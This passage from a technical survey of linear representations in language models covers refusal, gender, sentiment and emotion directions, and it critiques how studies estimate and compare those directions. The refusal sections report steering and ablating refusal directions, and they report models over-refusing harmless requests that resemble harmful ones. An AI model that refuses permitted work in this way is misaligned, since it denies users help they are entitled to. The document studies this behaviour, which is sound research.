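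The matrix contains some evidence of such an effect. The ordinary requests came from the WildGuardMix dataset. One safety category also came from that dataset, and another had its own matched harmless prompts. These two have an average cosine of 0.18 with the four non-safety categories. The average is 0.51 for the other five safety categories, whose prompts come from other datasets. Those five may resemble the non-safety categories partly because all of them differ from WildGuardMix in style. A control would be to run answerable prompts from the other datasets through the same procedure. If the direction from ordinary requests to cookery questions also had a cosine near 0.5 with the refusal directions, the overlap between the safety and non-safety categories would have little to do with refusal.

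Joad and colleagues controlled for subject matter. They labelled the prompts by topic and found that every category covered many topics, with none accounting for more than 12% of the total. They also rewrote prompts to keep the topic but change the reason for refusing. The clearest effect came from safety prompts rewritten as requests beyond the model's abilities. A direction rebuilt from these prompts raised the number of refusals that cited the model's abilities from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewritings moved the count by only four to seven, and two did not move it the intended way.

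### How different directions can have one effect

When Joad and colleagues added the directions to activations, the geometric differences hardly seemed to matter. At high strength, almost every direction made Gemma refuse nearly all prompts, harmful and harmless. The same happened in Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, except with the direction for incomplete requests, which raised the refusal rate to only about two thirds in Llama and half in Qwen. Joad and colleagues describe the directions as a single control knob for whether a model refuses, and say the differences between directions mainly affect how it refuses.

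Tests at high strength can't distinguish the directions well, however, because every refusal rate is close to 100%. At an intermediate strength in Gemma, all 11 directions made the model refuse 91–99% of harmful prompts, but it refused 38–40% of harmless prompts with the four non-safety directions and 56–82% with the seven safety directions. Joad and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the curves differ at moderate strength and become nearly identical only as strength increases.

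Part of the common effect follows from the cosines between the directions. The average of 11 perpendicular unit vectors would have a length of 0.30, but the average of these 11 has a length of 0.77. Each direction's cosine with this average lies between 0.57 and 0.96, so pushing activations along any of the 11 also pushes them along a common component. If that component controls refusal, a large enough push along any of the directions will produce refusal, and directions with smaller cosines will need larger pushes.

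Removing a direction doesn't allow this compensation because there is no coefficient to increase. Removing a direction with a cosine of 0.6 to the common component removes only 36% of that component. Consistent with this, Joad and colleagues found that removing a single category's direction had uneven effects that mostly carried over poorly to other categories. Whether two directions appear to "do the same thing" can therefore depend on the test, since addition can show causal transfer between directions that overlap only partly, while removal requires them to be close.

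The common component may not be specific to refusal. If it mostly represents the difference from ordinary requests, strong steering might make the model refuse because the activation no longer resembles a request it can answer. Joad and colleagues' random controls don't test this, because random directions lack that component. Steering with the direction from the cookery control would test it.

A second explanation is that different directions feed into the same later computation. In the earlier example of a model that answers "true" whenever x + y is large, adding to x and adding to y have the same effect although the directions are perpendicular. Joad and colleagues looked for common structure with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For each of 11 categories, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more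 often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered ordinary ones, and kept the top 1,000. At each of three layers, between 878 and 893 features were in all 11 lists.

That is far more overlap than random lists would have by chance, but random lists are again the wrong comparison. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) reports that the autoencoder for Gemma's layer 20 has about 91 features active on a typical token. Joad and colleagues read a single token position, where the text is the same in every prompt. If fewer than 1,000 features differ between the two sets of prompts, features tied at zero would fill the rest of each list, and they could be the same features every time. Lists built from randomly relabelled prompts would show how much of the overlap arises this way.

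### Refusing in a different register

Khindkar and Povarova made a narrower comparison in Gemma-2-9B between refusals of harmful requests and refusals of questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" At layer 20 of 42, they fitted one linear classifier to separate harmful from neutral prompts and another to separate questions about the model from neutral prompts. The cosine similarity between the two weight vectors was 0.25.

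Khindkar and Povarova fitted each classifier to only ten prompts per category in a 3,584-dimensional space, and they gave no reliability ceiling. The difference in means for harmful versus neutral prompts had a cosine of only 0.68 with the weight vector of the first classifier, which was fitted to the same prompts. They take this to mean that the difference-in-means direction mixes several components. But with so little data, two estimation methods can also disagree this much on a single contrast, and a cosine of 0.25 between contrasts is less striking if two estimates of the same contrast reach only 0.68.

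The behavioural result doesn't depend on the classifiers, since the steering used differences in means. When the harmful direction was added while the model was being asked about itself, it still refused, but its use of words and phrases about safety and harm rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size gave 1.1 to 2.2. One limitation is that the word list includes stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot provide". Adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests had a much smaller effect on wording. Transfer between the two kinds of refusal is therefore asymmetric, which cosine similarity can't show because it is symmetric.

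This fits Joad and colleagues' finding that the direction affects the style of a refusal, though the effect seems to depend on the model. In Gemma, four of their 11 directions mostly produced refusals that cited the model's abilities or an unclear request. In Llama, only two did, and the other nine mostly produced safety refusals.

Khindkar and Povarova also compared layers 9, 20 and 31. At each layer they intervened on the autoencoder features most associated with each kind of refusal and measured how far the model's replies moved towards compliance, on a scale from 0 to 5. Intervening on the harmful-request features moved replies to harmful requests by 0.05 at layer 9, 0.85 at layer 20 and 0.75 at layer 31. The same intervention barely moved replies to questions about the model at layer 20 (0.05), but at layer 31 it moved them by 0.65, almost as much as replies to harmful requests. With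 20 prompts per category, the 95% interval for the 0.65 shift runs from 0.05 to 1.35.

The cosine also rose with depth in the smaller Gemma-2-2B, from 0.28 at layer 12 to 0.39 at layer 20 of 26. Both results suggest that the two kinds of refusal start out separate and grow more alike in the later layers, where the model prepares its reply. This is plausible because both lead to similar words. Khindkar and Povarova instead interpret the layer profiles as two distinct mechanisms. With only three layers and small samples, the data are too limited to show which description is better.

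### Refusals of harmless requests

Models also refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as translating a sentence that contains violent language. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, argue that refusals of harmful requests have the same direction across tasks, while these *over-refusals* have a different direction for each task and span a higher-dimensional subspace.

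In Llama-3.1-8B, the average over-refusal direction had a cosine of 0.41 with the harmful-refusal direction at layer 17, which Maskey and colleagues interpret as partial overlap. Both directions subtract the same mean, that of harmless requests the model answered, so by the same triangle argument, three unrelated groups equally far from one another would give 0.5. In an extended dataset with 12 tasks, the cosine in the same model was 0.67. In Gemma-3-4B it was 0.90, which leaves little difference between the two kinds of refusal. Joad and colleagues, using another dataset, found a cosine of about 0.10 for a similar pair of directions in Gemma-2-9B. The over-refusal and refusal directions thus range from nearly perpendicular to nearly parallel, depending on the model and the prompts.

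To measure whether tasks share a direction, Maskey and colleagues computed how much of a set of per-task directions a single best direction captures.

| Model | Refusal of harmful requests | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

They call the result decisive only for Llama. Even there, sample size may account for part of the gap. Six of the 12 tasks produced more than three over-refusals, and five of those six produced only 11 to 18 each. Refusals of harmful requests were more common, with 56 to 63 examples in four of the same six tasks. Directions estimated from about a dozen examples are noisier, and noise makes directions look less alike, so over-refusal would seem more task-dependent even if both kinds of refusal were equally shared across tasks. Estimating the harmful-refusal directions from equally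 small samples would test this.

Their evidence for a higher rank is also indirect. They counted the principal components needed to explain 80% of the variance in the activations of refused prompts, and over-refusals needed more. That count reflects all variation among the prompts, including topic and wording, so it doesn't show how many directions carry refusal.

### Refusal across languages

Translation changes the words of a request but keeps its meaning, so it is a demanding test of whether a direction is shared. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) covers 14 languages. A direction from any language in which the model reliably refuses harmful requests also controlled refusal in the other languages, and the directions were roughly parallel.

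The paper also compares layers by computing the cosine similarity between one language's refusal direction at its chosen layer and another language's difference in means at each layer. The similarity consistently peaked in the middle layers, around layers 15 to 19 in Qwen2.5-7B and 19 to 23 in Gemma-2-9B. The lower similarity at other layers could reflect a direction that changes with depth, weaker agreement between languages, or both.

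Of the 14 languages, only Yoruba has few resources for language technology by the usual criteria. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and tested them in Qwen2.5-14B. The model complied with 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik.

The Belarusian refusal direction was closely aligned with the English one and had similar effects when Ivanova intervened with it in other languages. The Bashkir direction was nearly perpendicular to the English one, with a cosine of about −0.01 at layer 30, where Ivanova estimated the English direction. Adding the English direction nevertheless reduced compliance in Bashkir from 88% to 41%. It also reduced compliance from 92% to 43% in Tajik and from 25% to 1% in Belarusian.

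The most likely reason is that the Bashkir direction isn't a refusal direction. The difference in means contrasts harmful with harmless requests, and in English it captures refusal because the model refuses nearly all the harmful ones. In Bashkir the model refuses only about one in eight, so the same contrast mostly captures other differences between the two sets of prompts. Harmful and harmless prompts are also much less separated in Bashkir activations, with a silhouette score (a measure of how distinct two clusters are, at most 1) of 0.05, against 0.36 in English. Removing the Bashkir direction made the model refuse more often in Bashkir, whereas removing a refusal direction should make it refuse less often.

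Ivanova also found that the Bashkir direction aligns better with the English one at later layers, around 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at earlier ones, around 20 to 25, and concludes that these languages represent refusal at different depths. If so, a study that compares languages at a single layer would miss real sharing. But the peaks come from a search over all layers and five token positions, and the highest of that many cosines will exceed the one at a fixed layer even for noisy directions. To check for this, a researcher could shuffle the harmful and harmless labels of the Bashkir prompts many times, repeat the search each time, and see whether the real peak is higher than the shuffled ones.

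## Gender and sentiment subspaces built from paired examples

The refusal studies compare one group of prompts with another, so their directions also reflect any other differences between the groups. Matched pairs avoid much of this problem because subtracting one member's representation from the other's cancels most of what is irrelevant. "She" and "he" differ in little besides gender, and two film reviews that are identical except for their adjectives and verbs differ mainly in sentiment. Researchers have studied gender this way for a decade. The method's main weakness is that the choice of pairs determines which subspace it can find.

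### Ten pairs of words

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, looked for gender in a *word embedding*, a table that gives each word one vector regardless of context. Their main embedding was a 300-dimensional word2vec embedding trained on Google News articles. No single pair of words is reliable, because "man" can also be a verb or an exclamation and "grandfather" has a legal meaning that "grandmother" lacks, so they combined ten pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male.

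For each pair, they subtracted the midpoint of the two vectors from both words. If δ is the difference between the vectors, this leaves δ/2 for one word and −δ/2 for the other. They then took the leading eigenvectors of

C = ¼ (δ₁δ₁ᵀ + δ₂δ₂ᵀ + … + δ₁₀δ₁₀ᵀ)

This procedure does not subtract the average difference, unlike Sharma and colleagues' method for refusal and sycophancy. So if all ten differences point roughly the same way, the first eigenvector points that way too.

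The first component explained more than half of the variance in the ten differences, each rescaled to unit length. If every pair of differences had the same cosine c, that share would be 0.1 + 0.9c, so a share above half means a typical cosine above about 0.44. For comparison, Bolukbasi and colleagues drew ten random unit vectors in 300 dimensions, ran the same analysis, and averaged over 1,000 draws. The random vectors' shares fell gradually, as random-matrix theory predicts, from about 13% for the first component to 7% for the last. Bolukbasi and colleagues took the first component as the gender direction, but noted that the gender subspace could have more dimensions.

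Random vectors are as easy a baseline to beat here as they are for activations. Differences between unrelated words would have been a harder test. The same issue affects their measure of bias in occupation words. The average absolute cosine between these words and the gender direction was 0.08. They call this a substantial component, but a random direction in 300 dimensions would give about 0.046.

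Other checks support the direction. Each of the ten pairs correctly sorted 75–93% of the words that crowd workers had listed as male or female. Occupations fell in a similar order along the she–he axis in word2vec and in GloVe, a separately trained embedding of web text (rank correlation 0.81). Because the two embeddings have unrelated coordinates, this compares the words' scores along each axis rather than the axes themselves.

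### What a short list of pairs can find

Each term δδᵀ in the sum has rank one, so ten pairs give a subspace of at most ten dimensions, or nine after subtracting the average difference. This limit holds regardless of how many dimensions gender actually has.

Fewer than ten of these dimensions are likely to be meaningful. Suppose each difference is the sum of a shared gender vector and a private part unique to that pair, and the private parts are mutually perpendicular. If the shared vector makes up 30% of each difference's squared length, any two differences have a cosine of 0.3. The average of nine differences would then have a cosine of 0.89 with the shared vector, and the averages from two separate lists of nine pairs would have a cosine of 0.79 with each other. A short list therefore estimates the first direction fairly well. The remaining components would consist entirely of private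 parts, so a different list would produce different ones. A second gender dimension would stand out only if several pairs varied along it consistently, for example if the three pronoun pairs differed from the family words.

Subtracting one word in a pair from the other also cancels any dimension on which they agree. Bolukbasi and colleagues plotted words on a second, separately learned axis that distinguishes gender-specific words such as "she" and "he" from neutral ones. That axis is part of gender in the ordinary sense, but subtracting paired words would not reveal it, however many pairs were used.

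Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, tested whether the pairs lie in a linear subspace. They used kernel principal component analysis, which maps each word vector into a much larger space of non-linear features and finds the leading components of the pair differences there. After removing these components, they trained a classifier to tell formerly male-biased words from female-biased ones. On word2vec, its accuracy was 97% before removal, 70% after ordinary linear removal and about 72% after three kinds of non-linear removal. On GloVe, two non-linear methods matched the linear one at about 75%, and the third was much less effective, at 91%. They conclude that a linear subspace is a suitable assumption, at least compared with the kernels they tried.

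The two methods tie, but both are incomplete, since the classifier stayed well above 50% in every case. The kernel version also starts from word pairs, so its subspace of the larger space has at most one dimension per pair. The experiment shows that curving the subspace doesn't recover what the pairs miss. It covers only static embeddings, so it isn't direct evidence about the residual stream of a language model. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) notes that other researchers had already questioned the pair-based removal method that Vargas and Cotterell extended.

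### Gender information outside the pair directions

The best-known criticism is Gonen and Goldberg's *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), which examined the 1,000 words with the strongest gender bias in word2vec after Bolukbasi and colleagues' procedure had removed the gender direction. A clustering algorithm given no labels still separated male-biased from female-biased words with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the removal. A classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the bias of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy. Removing one direction hardly changes the distances between words, so "nurse" stays close to "receptionist" even when neither is closer to "she" than to "he".

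Ravfogel and colleagues, whose INLP method removes one probe direction after another, compared removing ten learned directions from GloVe embeddings with removing the ten pair differences. They labelled each word as male-biased or female-biased by its position along he–she, one of those pair differences. Removing the learned directions cut a linear classifier's accuracy on these labels from 100% to 54.4%, but removing the pair differences cut it only to 80.7%. The classifier could still predict many of the labels without the he–she direction, so it must have used other properties that correlate with that direction.

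Some of those properties may not strictly be gender. Gonen and Goldberg's most male-biased words include "rookie" and "training_camp", and their most female-biased words include "mums" and "breastfeeding". A classifier could separate many such words by topic. Whether sport belongs in the gender subspace depends on what the researcher means by gender, and each additional correlate raises the subspace's apparent rank.

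Ravfogel and colleagues' claim that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions also depends on INLP. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) repeated their gender experiments with a single projection based on the class means. This projection protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less, although INLP did better on one test of stereotyped associations. As with the series of truth probes, the number of INLP rounds is a poor estimate of rank. Removing the span of the ten pair differences did not bring the classifier close to chance, as it would have if that span contained the difference between the class means. The pairs therefore miss a good part of a direction that a larger set of labelled words can supply.

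After 35 rounds of INLP, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85% accuracy, while the non-linear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used fell to chance. A claim that no gender information is left therefore holds only for the type of classifier tested.

### From word tables to contextual models

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, applied the pair method to ELMo, an early model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence. They swapped the gendered words in 400 sentences (such as "he" to "she") and subtracted the occupation word's vector in one version from its vector in the other. In "The developer corrected the secretary because she made a mistake", for example, only the pronoun changes, so the difference between the two vectors for "secretary" measures how much the pronoun's gender affects them.

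They found two leading components, where GloVe has one. In a plot of selected words, the first separated male from female contexts, and the second separated words such as "lawyer" and "developer" from "cashier" and "nurse". They call these contextual and occupational gender. With 400 pairs, the sample size doesn't limit the rank to a small number, so this is better evidence for a second dimension than ten pairs could provide. But they describe no random comparison, and they based the labels on a handful of plotted sentences. The second component might also reflect a factor that affects how strongly the pronoun influences the occupation word, such as the distance between them.

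*Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) compared ELMo's gender components with those of random words. *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (2019) tested a gender direction in ELMo's first layer, which gives each word a fixed vector. The difference between the vectors for "he" and "she" was enough to identify a strong gender direction there. Removing that direction before the two later layers ran made the model's inferences about gendered sentences more neutral. Later layers evidently use gender information from the first layer, but this doesn't show that they keep it along the same direction.

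An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) repeated Bolukbasi and colleagues' analysis on more recent models in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, using nine of the ten pairs. They left out Mary–John so they could test the direction on first names. They averaged each word's vector over 6,000 Wikipedia contexts. The first component explained 32–42% of the variance, depending on the model. If the nine differences had equal lengths and equal pairwise cosines, those cosines would be roughly a quarter to a third. As a null, they used ten pairs of random words in Llama-3.1-8B, for which the variance explained declined more gradually across components. This null is stricter than random vectors because it uses the model's real activations.

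They then trained classifiers to predict the usual gender of 470 first names, using either the whole vector or just one coordinate.

| Model | Whole vector | First component | Second component | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 75% | 51% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 68% | 58% | 55% |
| OLMo-7B | 77% | 81% | 55% | 56% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 66% | 71% | 49% | 56% |

The first component transfers from words like "mother" to names like "Maria" about as well as the whole vector does, except in Mistral. It can do better than the whole vector because a classifier trained on the whole vector has thousands of inputs and only about 330 training names, so it overfits.

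The second component performs near chance in most models, but gender could still have a second dimension, since a component might distinguish pronouns from nouns without carrying information about names. An and colleagues also tested the average of the first two components, which did worse than the first alone. However, the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so that average could as easily have been their difference. A direct test of a two-dimensional subspace would give the classifier both coordinates. This matters most for Mistral, where An and colleagues suspect that two components capture gender better than one. Their later analysis uses only the first component, so the evidence is about the first direction.

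Controlling the gender of a model's output doesn't require removing gender from its activations. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) converted the last activation in Llama-2-7B from one gender to the other before the model predicted its next word. The model then preferred words of the new gender in 99.2% of cases. Newly trained probes recovered the original gender 78.1% of the time from unmodified activations, 63.3% after this conversion, and 89–99% after conversion by the baseline methods.

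### Gender across languages

In *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models*, Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) tested whether a gender subspace is shared across languages. They used short biographies in English, French and Spanish, and averaged the last-layer activations of multilingual BERT, a small language model. They trained a gender probe in each language and applied it to the others. They then ran 100 rounds of INLP in one language, removed the resulting subspace from the activations of another, and trained a new gender classifier on what remained.

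| Test language | Majority class | Own probe | Probes from the other two | New classifier after removing own subspace | New classifier after removing another language's subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53.7% | 99.3% | 97.3–98.1% | 53.7% | 97.6–98.1% |
| French | 71.5% | 97.5% | 94.6–96.0% | 71.4% | 94.9–95.1% |
| Spanish | 72.6% | 86.0% | 84.0–84.1% | 72.5% | 82.6–82.8% |

Gender readout transfers almost perfectly across languages, but removal hardly transfers at all. Gonen and colleagues explain this by partial sharing. The dominant gender directions are similar enough across languages for a probe to work, but each language also has its own directions, which a new classifier can use after the shared ones are removed. They measured overlap by a drop in variance, so their results are not comparable with projector overlaps.

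Failed erasure can be weak evidence against sharing. In the truth example, a tilt of eight degrees left a seventh of the difference between classes. Much more remains here. With normally distributed scores, an accuracy of 99.3% requires the two classes to be about 4.9 standard deviations apart, and 97.6% requires about 4.0, so removing the French subspace reduced the separation in English by only about a fifth. A slight tilt could explain this only if the remaining difference lay along directions with very little noise.

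Some of the language-specific part may be grammar. French and Spanish mark gender on adjectives and many job titles ("directeur", "directrice"), so a French biography contains many gender cues that an English one lacks. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, separate grammatical gender from semantic gender in Spanish and French. They estimated a grammatical direction from about 6,000 nouns for inanimate objects in each language, then checked whether removing it preserved the difference between masculine and feminine job titles. Estimating the direction from the difference between class averages worked better than using trained classifiers, and neutral template sentences gave a cleaner direction than Wikipedia text. They used only the final layer, so the study doesn't show whether the separation holds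 in other layers.

Bansal, Garimella and colleagues (2021), in *Debiasing Multilingual Word Embeddings*, compared gender subspaces for English, Hindi, Bengali and Telugu, built from 15 to 21 word pairs per language, and found them significantly different. The embeddings are static and come from separate models, so the researchers first had to map them into a common space with a bilingual dictionary. Errors in that map would make any two subspaces look less alike. The word pairs also can't match exactly across languages. For example, Bengali uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so it has no equivalent of the pair that Bolukbasi and colleagues considered most dependable.

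Evidence from larger models is more favourable to sharing. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, trained sparse autoencoders on Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B and found features for grammatical gender, number and tense that many languages share. Removing only these multilingual features reduced classifier performance to near chance across languages. This appears to be the opposite of the result from multilingual BERT, but Brinkmann and colleagues removed features chosen because several languages use them, whereas Gonen and colleagues removed whatever INLP found in one language. The two studies also used different models and examined different types of gender.

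Fewer studies have examined layers. *It's How You Ask* (2026) used 1,034 pairs of prompts, one in language typical of women and the other in language typical of men. It replaced the first prompt's activations with the second's at each of 28 layers in turn, and the output changed most at the earliest layers. That result is hard to interpret, because swapping the activations at layer 0 is nearly the same as swapping the words. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) computed a candidate gender vector at each layer and scored it by how well it predicted gender disparities in the model's output. Neither study measured the angle between vectors at different layers, so they show which layers best predict or most affect the output, but not whether the gender subspace changes between layers.

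### A sentiment direction from film-review templates

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 small and two Pythia models (1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters). They filled templates such as "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it" with positive or negative words, then estimated a sentiment direction at each layer in five ways: the difference in means, a logistic probe, the first principal component, the line between the centres of two clusters, and DAS, which optimises a direction by its effect on the model's output.

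In GPT-2 small's first layer, the cosines between the five directions ranged from 0.73 (DAS and clustering) to 0.99 (the probe and the difference in means). A random direction had cosines of at most 0.024 with any of them. Tigges and colleagues conclude that all five approximate the same direction. Their agreement is a good check on the estimation method, but it doesn't show that other texts or layers share the direction, because all five came from the same adjectives at the same layer.

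In the more demanding test, Tigges and colleagues paired real positive and negative film reviews of equal length from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They swapped only the part of the activation along the toy sentiment direction, then measured how far this moved the model's preference between a positive and a negative verdict and how often the verdict flipped. They also let DAS use two or three dimensions. The results below are for Pythia-1.4B, at the best layer for each method.

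| Swapped part of the activation | Preference moved, toy reviews | Verdicts flipped, toy reviews | Preference moved, real reviews | Verdicts flipped, real reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, one dimension | 110% | 100% | 47% | 54% |
| DAS, two dimensions | 110% | 96% | 43% | 49% |
| DAS, three dimensions | 110% | 96% | 36% | 39% |
| Difference in means | 74% | 82% | 28% | 17% |
| Random direction | 0.4% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

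The swap's causal effect clearly transfers from templates to real reviews, but it is less than half as large there. Extra dimensions didn't help on the templates and made transfer worse, probably because they fitted details of the templates. The sentiment that transfers is therefore close to one-dimensional. However, the templates vary only one thing, so they couldn't have revealed a dimension that matters in sarcastic or mixed reviews. Tigges and colleagues ask whether they found a universal sentiment direction or only the first principal component of several directions that different tasks use.

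They also found a direction for emotionally loaded words in general. If x is that direction and y is the sentiment direction, positive words lie along x + y and negative words along x − y. The truth plane has the same form. Subtracting a negative review from a positive one cancels x and leaves 2y, just as subtracting "he" from "she" cancels what makes both words gendered. Paired examples can therefore make a two-dimensional concept look one-dimensional.

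Transfer was best at intermediate layers, with each direction trained and tested at the same layer. A smaller experiment by Tigges and colleagues tested a direction across layers. They wrote 27 phrases in which a negation reverses a word's sentiment, such as "You never fail", and measured the word's position along GPT-2 small's first-layer sentiment direction at layers 1 and 10. The position changed sign between the two layers in 78–100% of the phrases, depending on the estimation method. About half would change sign by chance if the two positions were unrelated. Leaving part of the residual stream unchanged could preserve the sign but not reverse it, so the later layers must have written the opposite sentiment along roughly the same direction. This is good evidence that the direction is shared across layers, although it covers one small model and a few phrases.

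### Sentiment stored at commas

Sentiment also provides one of the best tests of whether a subspace is shared across token positions. Tigges and colleagues took real reviews that contain at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8B classifies correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the DAS sentiment directions at every token and layer lowered accuracy to 62%, a loss of 76% of the accuracy above chance (50%). Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, a loss of 36% of the accuracy above chance. Removing random directions had an effect below 1%.

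A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have copied sentiment from earlier words to the comma and later read it from there. It must also have stored that sentiment along a direction close to the one found with the templates, because otherwise removing that direction at commas would have had about as little effect as removing a random one.

As an additional control, Tigges and colleagues replaced the whole activation at each comma with the average comma activation, which removed everything specific to the review. Accuracy fell by 19 points, only one more than when they removed the single direction. For this task, nearly everything the model uses from the commas therefore lies along that direction.

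Commas account for nearly half of the lost accuracy (18 of 38 points) but only a quarter of the reduction in the gap between the model's scores for the two verdicts (18 of 71 percentage points). Accuracy changes only when an example crosses the decision boundary, so the score gap is probably the better measure of how much sentiment information passes through commas.

The model relies more on punctuation in longer texts. In short stories about characters who love or hate parties, changing the activations at the full stops after those statements had 0.29 times the effect of changing the activations at the statements. With 22 irrelevant tokens inserted after each statement, the ratio rose to 1.15. These experiments changed whole activations, so they show that the positions matter but not that the sentiment direction is the same at each one.

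### Emotions across layers and model sizes

Recent work uses many emotions instead of a single contrast between positive and negative. According to *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues extracted 171 emotion vectors from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the main axes are *valence* (positive or negative) and *arousal* (excited or calm). Excitement and anger are both high in arousal, so a contrast between positive and negative reviews would tend to cancel arousal out.

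*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) measured valence and arousal layer by layer. Each emotion's position on the first principal component of the emotion vectors correlated with human valence ratings at 0.89 in layer 4 and above 0.80 in most middle layers. Arousal did not line up with a single component and had to be recovered by regression over several. The emotions formed a circle in the fitted valence–arousal plane at layer 31 and similar circles at other layers. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence of non-linear structure in the same two properties, so a flat plane may contain the emotions without fully describing their arrangement.

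These results show that the emotions have a similar arrangement at each layer, but not that the plane stays in the same place. If the whole plane rotated between layers 10 and 20, every distance between emotions and every correlation with human ratings would be unchanged, but a valence probe from layer 10 could fail completely at layer 20. Measuring the principal angles between the planes at the two layers would show whether the plane moves.

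Unless researchers first fit a map between two models, they can compare only how each model arranges its emotion representations. Hollowell's *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) compares this arrangement in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each before and after instruction tuning. In all six models, the first component correlated with human valence ratings at between 0.71 and 0.78. Its share of the variance fell with model size, from 31.6% to 26.7% in the untuned models and from 31.9% to 27.3% in the tuned ones. More than two thirds of the variation among emotions lies outside the first component, and larger models spread it over more directions. Instruction tuning changed the correlations with valence and arousal by no more than Hollowell's estimates of noise.

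Hollowell also found indirect evidence that the emotion vectors change with depth. The test ranks all 256,000 vocabulary tokens by how strongly each emotion vector points towards them and records the rank of the emotion's name. In the two smaller models, the typical name was in the top 10,000 from the start. In the 27B models, it began near chance, stayed outside the top 10,000 for half the network, and jumped into it at layer 23. The token directions are the same for every layer, so the emotion vectors must differ before and after layer 23. Each vector could have gained a new component while otherwise staying stable, or the whole set could have rotated, and the ranking test can't distinguish the two.

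## Predictions from theory about orthogonality in concept hierarchies

For taxonomies, such as organism, animal, mammal and dog, a theory predicts how concept directions relate, whereas researchers studying truth, refusal, gender and sentiment estimated directions from examples and then compared them. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, argue that "mammal" and "bird" share the direction for "animal", and that the differences between them are perpendicular to it. This prediction is exact enough to test, but random words can also satisfy it.

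### An inner product for output words

The theory concerns the last step of a language model, which turns the last layer's activation λ into next-token probabilities. Every token in the vocabulary has a fixed *unembedding vector* γ with the same dimension as λ, and its probability is proportional to exp(λ·γ). Only these dot products affect the output, so the model's behaviour doesn't determine the angle between two unembedding vectors. For example, a linear transformation that leaves (1, 0) in place and moves (0, 1) to (1, 1) turns a right angle into 45 degrees. If we apply it to the unembedding vectors and its inverse transpose to the activations, every probability stays the same.

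Any claim that two output concepts are perpendicular therefore depends on a choice of inner product. Park and colleagues use a *causal inner product*, under which two concepts are perpendicular if a speaker can vary them independently, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it describes. They estimate it by *whitening* the unembedding vectors:

g = Σ^(−1/2) (γ − γ̄)

Here γ̄ is the average unembedding vector and Σ is the covariance matrix over the vocabulary. After whitening, the vectors have variance 1 in every direction and their coordinates are uncorrelated.

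Whitening also brings the vectors of unrelated words closer to orthogonal, because it raises the participation ratio to its maximum, the model's full width. In Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions, two unrelated words then have a typical cosine of about 0.02.

### Why "animal" should be perpendicular to the step to "mammal"

Adding a vector a to the whitened activation changes the log-odds of token y₁ over token y₀ by a·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)). A vector that represents only "animal" should raise the odds of every animal word relative to every other word, without changing the odds of "cat" against "dog" or of "chair" against "table". Its dot product with g(y) must therefore be one constant for all animal words and another for all other words. Choosing a suitable origin makes the second constant zero. Park and colleagues scale a so that the first equals |a|².

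Let m be the vector for "mammal", built the same way. The step m − a then has these dot products:

| Word | Dot product with m − a |
|---|---|
| Mammal | \|m\|² − \|a\|² |
| Other animal | −\|a\|² |
| Anything else | 0 |

Adding the step shifts probability between mammals and other animals. Adding a must not change that balance, so Park and colleagues conclude that the two are perpendicular:

a · (m − a) = 0

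The same reasoning gives three more relations. The vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between "bird" and "mammal", and so is the difference between "animal" and "plant". Successive steps down the tree, such as from "organism" to "animal" and from "animal" to "mammal", are also perpendicular.

These relations determine how much related concepts should overlap. Since a·m = |a|², the cosine between "animal" and "mammal" is |a|/|m|. Suppose the steps from "animal" to "mammal" and from "animal" to "bird" are perpendicular to each other, and the "mammal" and "bird" vectors are each 1.5 times as long as a. Then each has a cosine of 0.67 with "animal", and they have a cosine of 0.44 with each other, which comes entirely from their shared "animal" component. The contrasts among mammals, birds, reptiles and fish would span a three-dimensional subspace perpendicular to a.

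### The WordNet test

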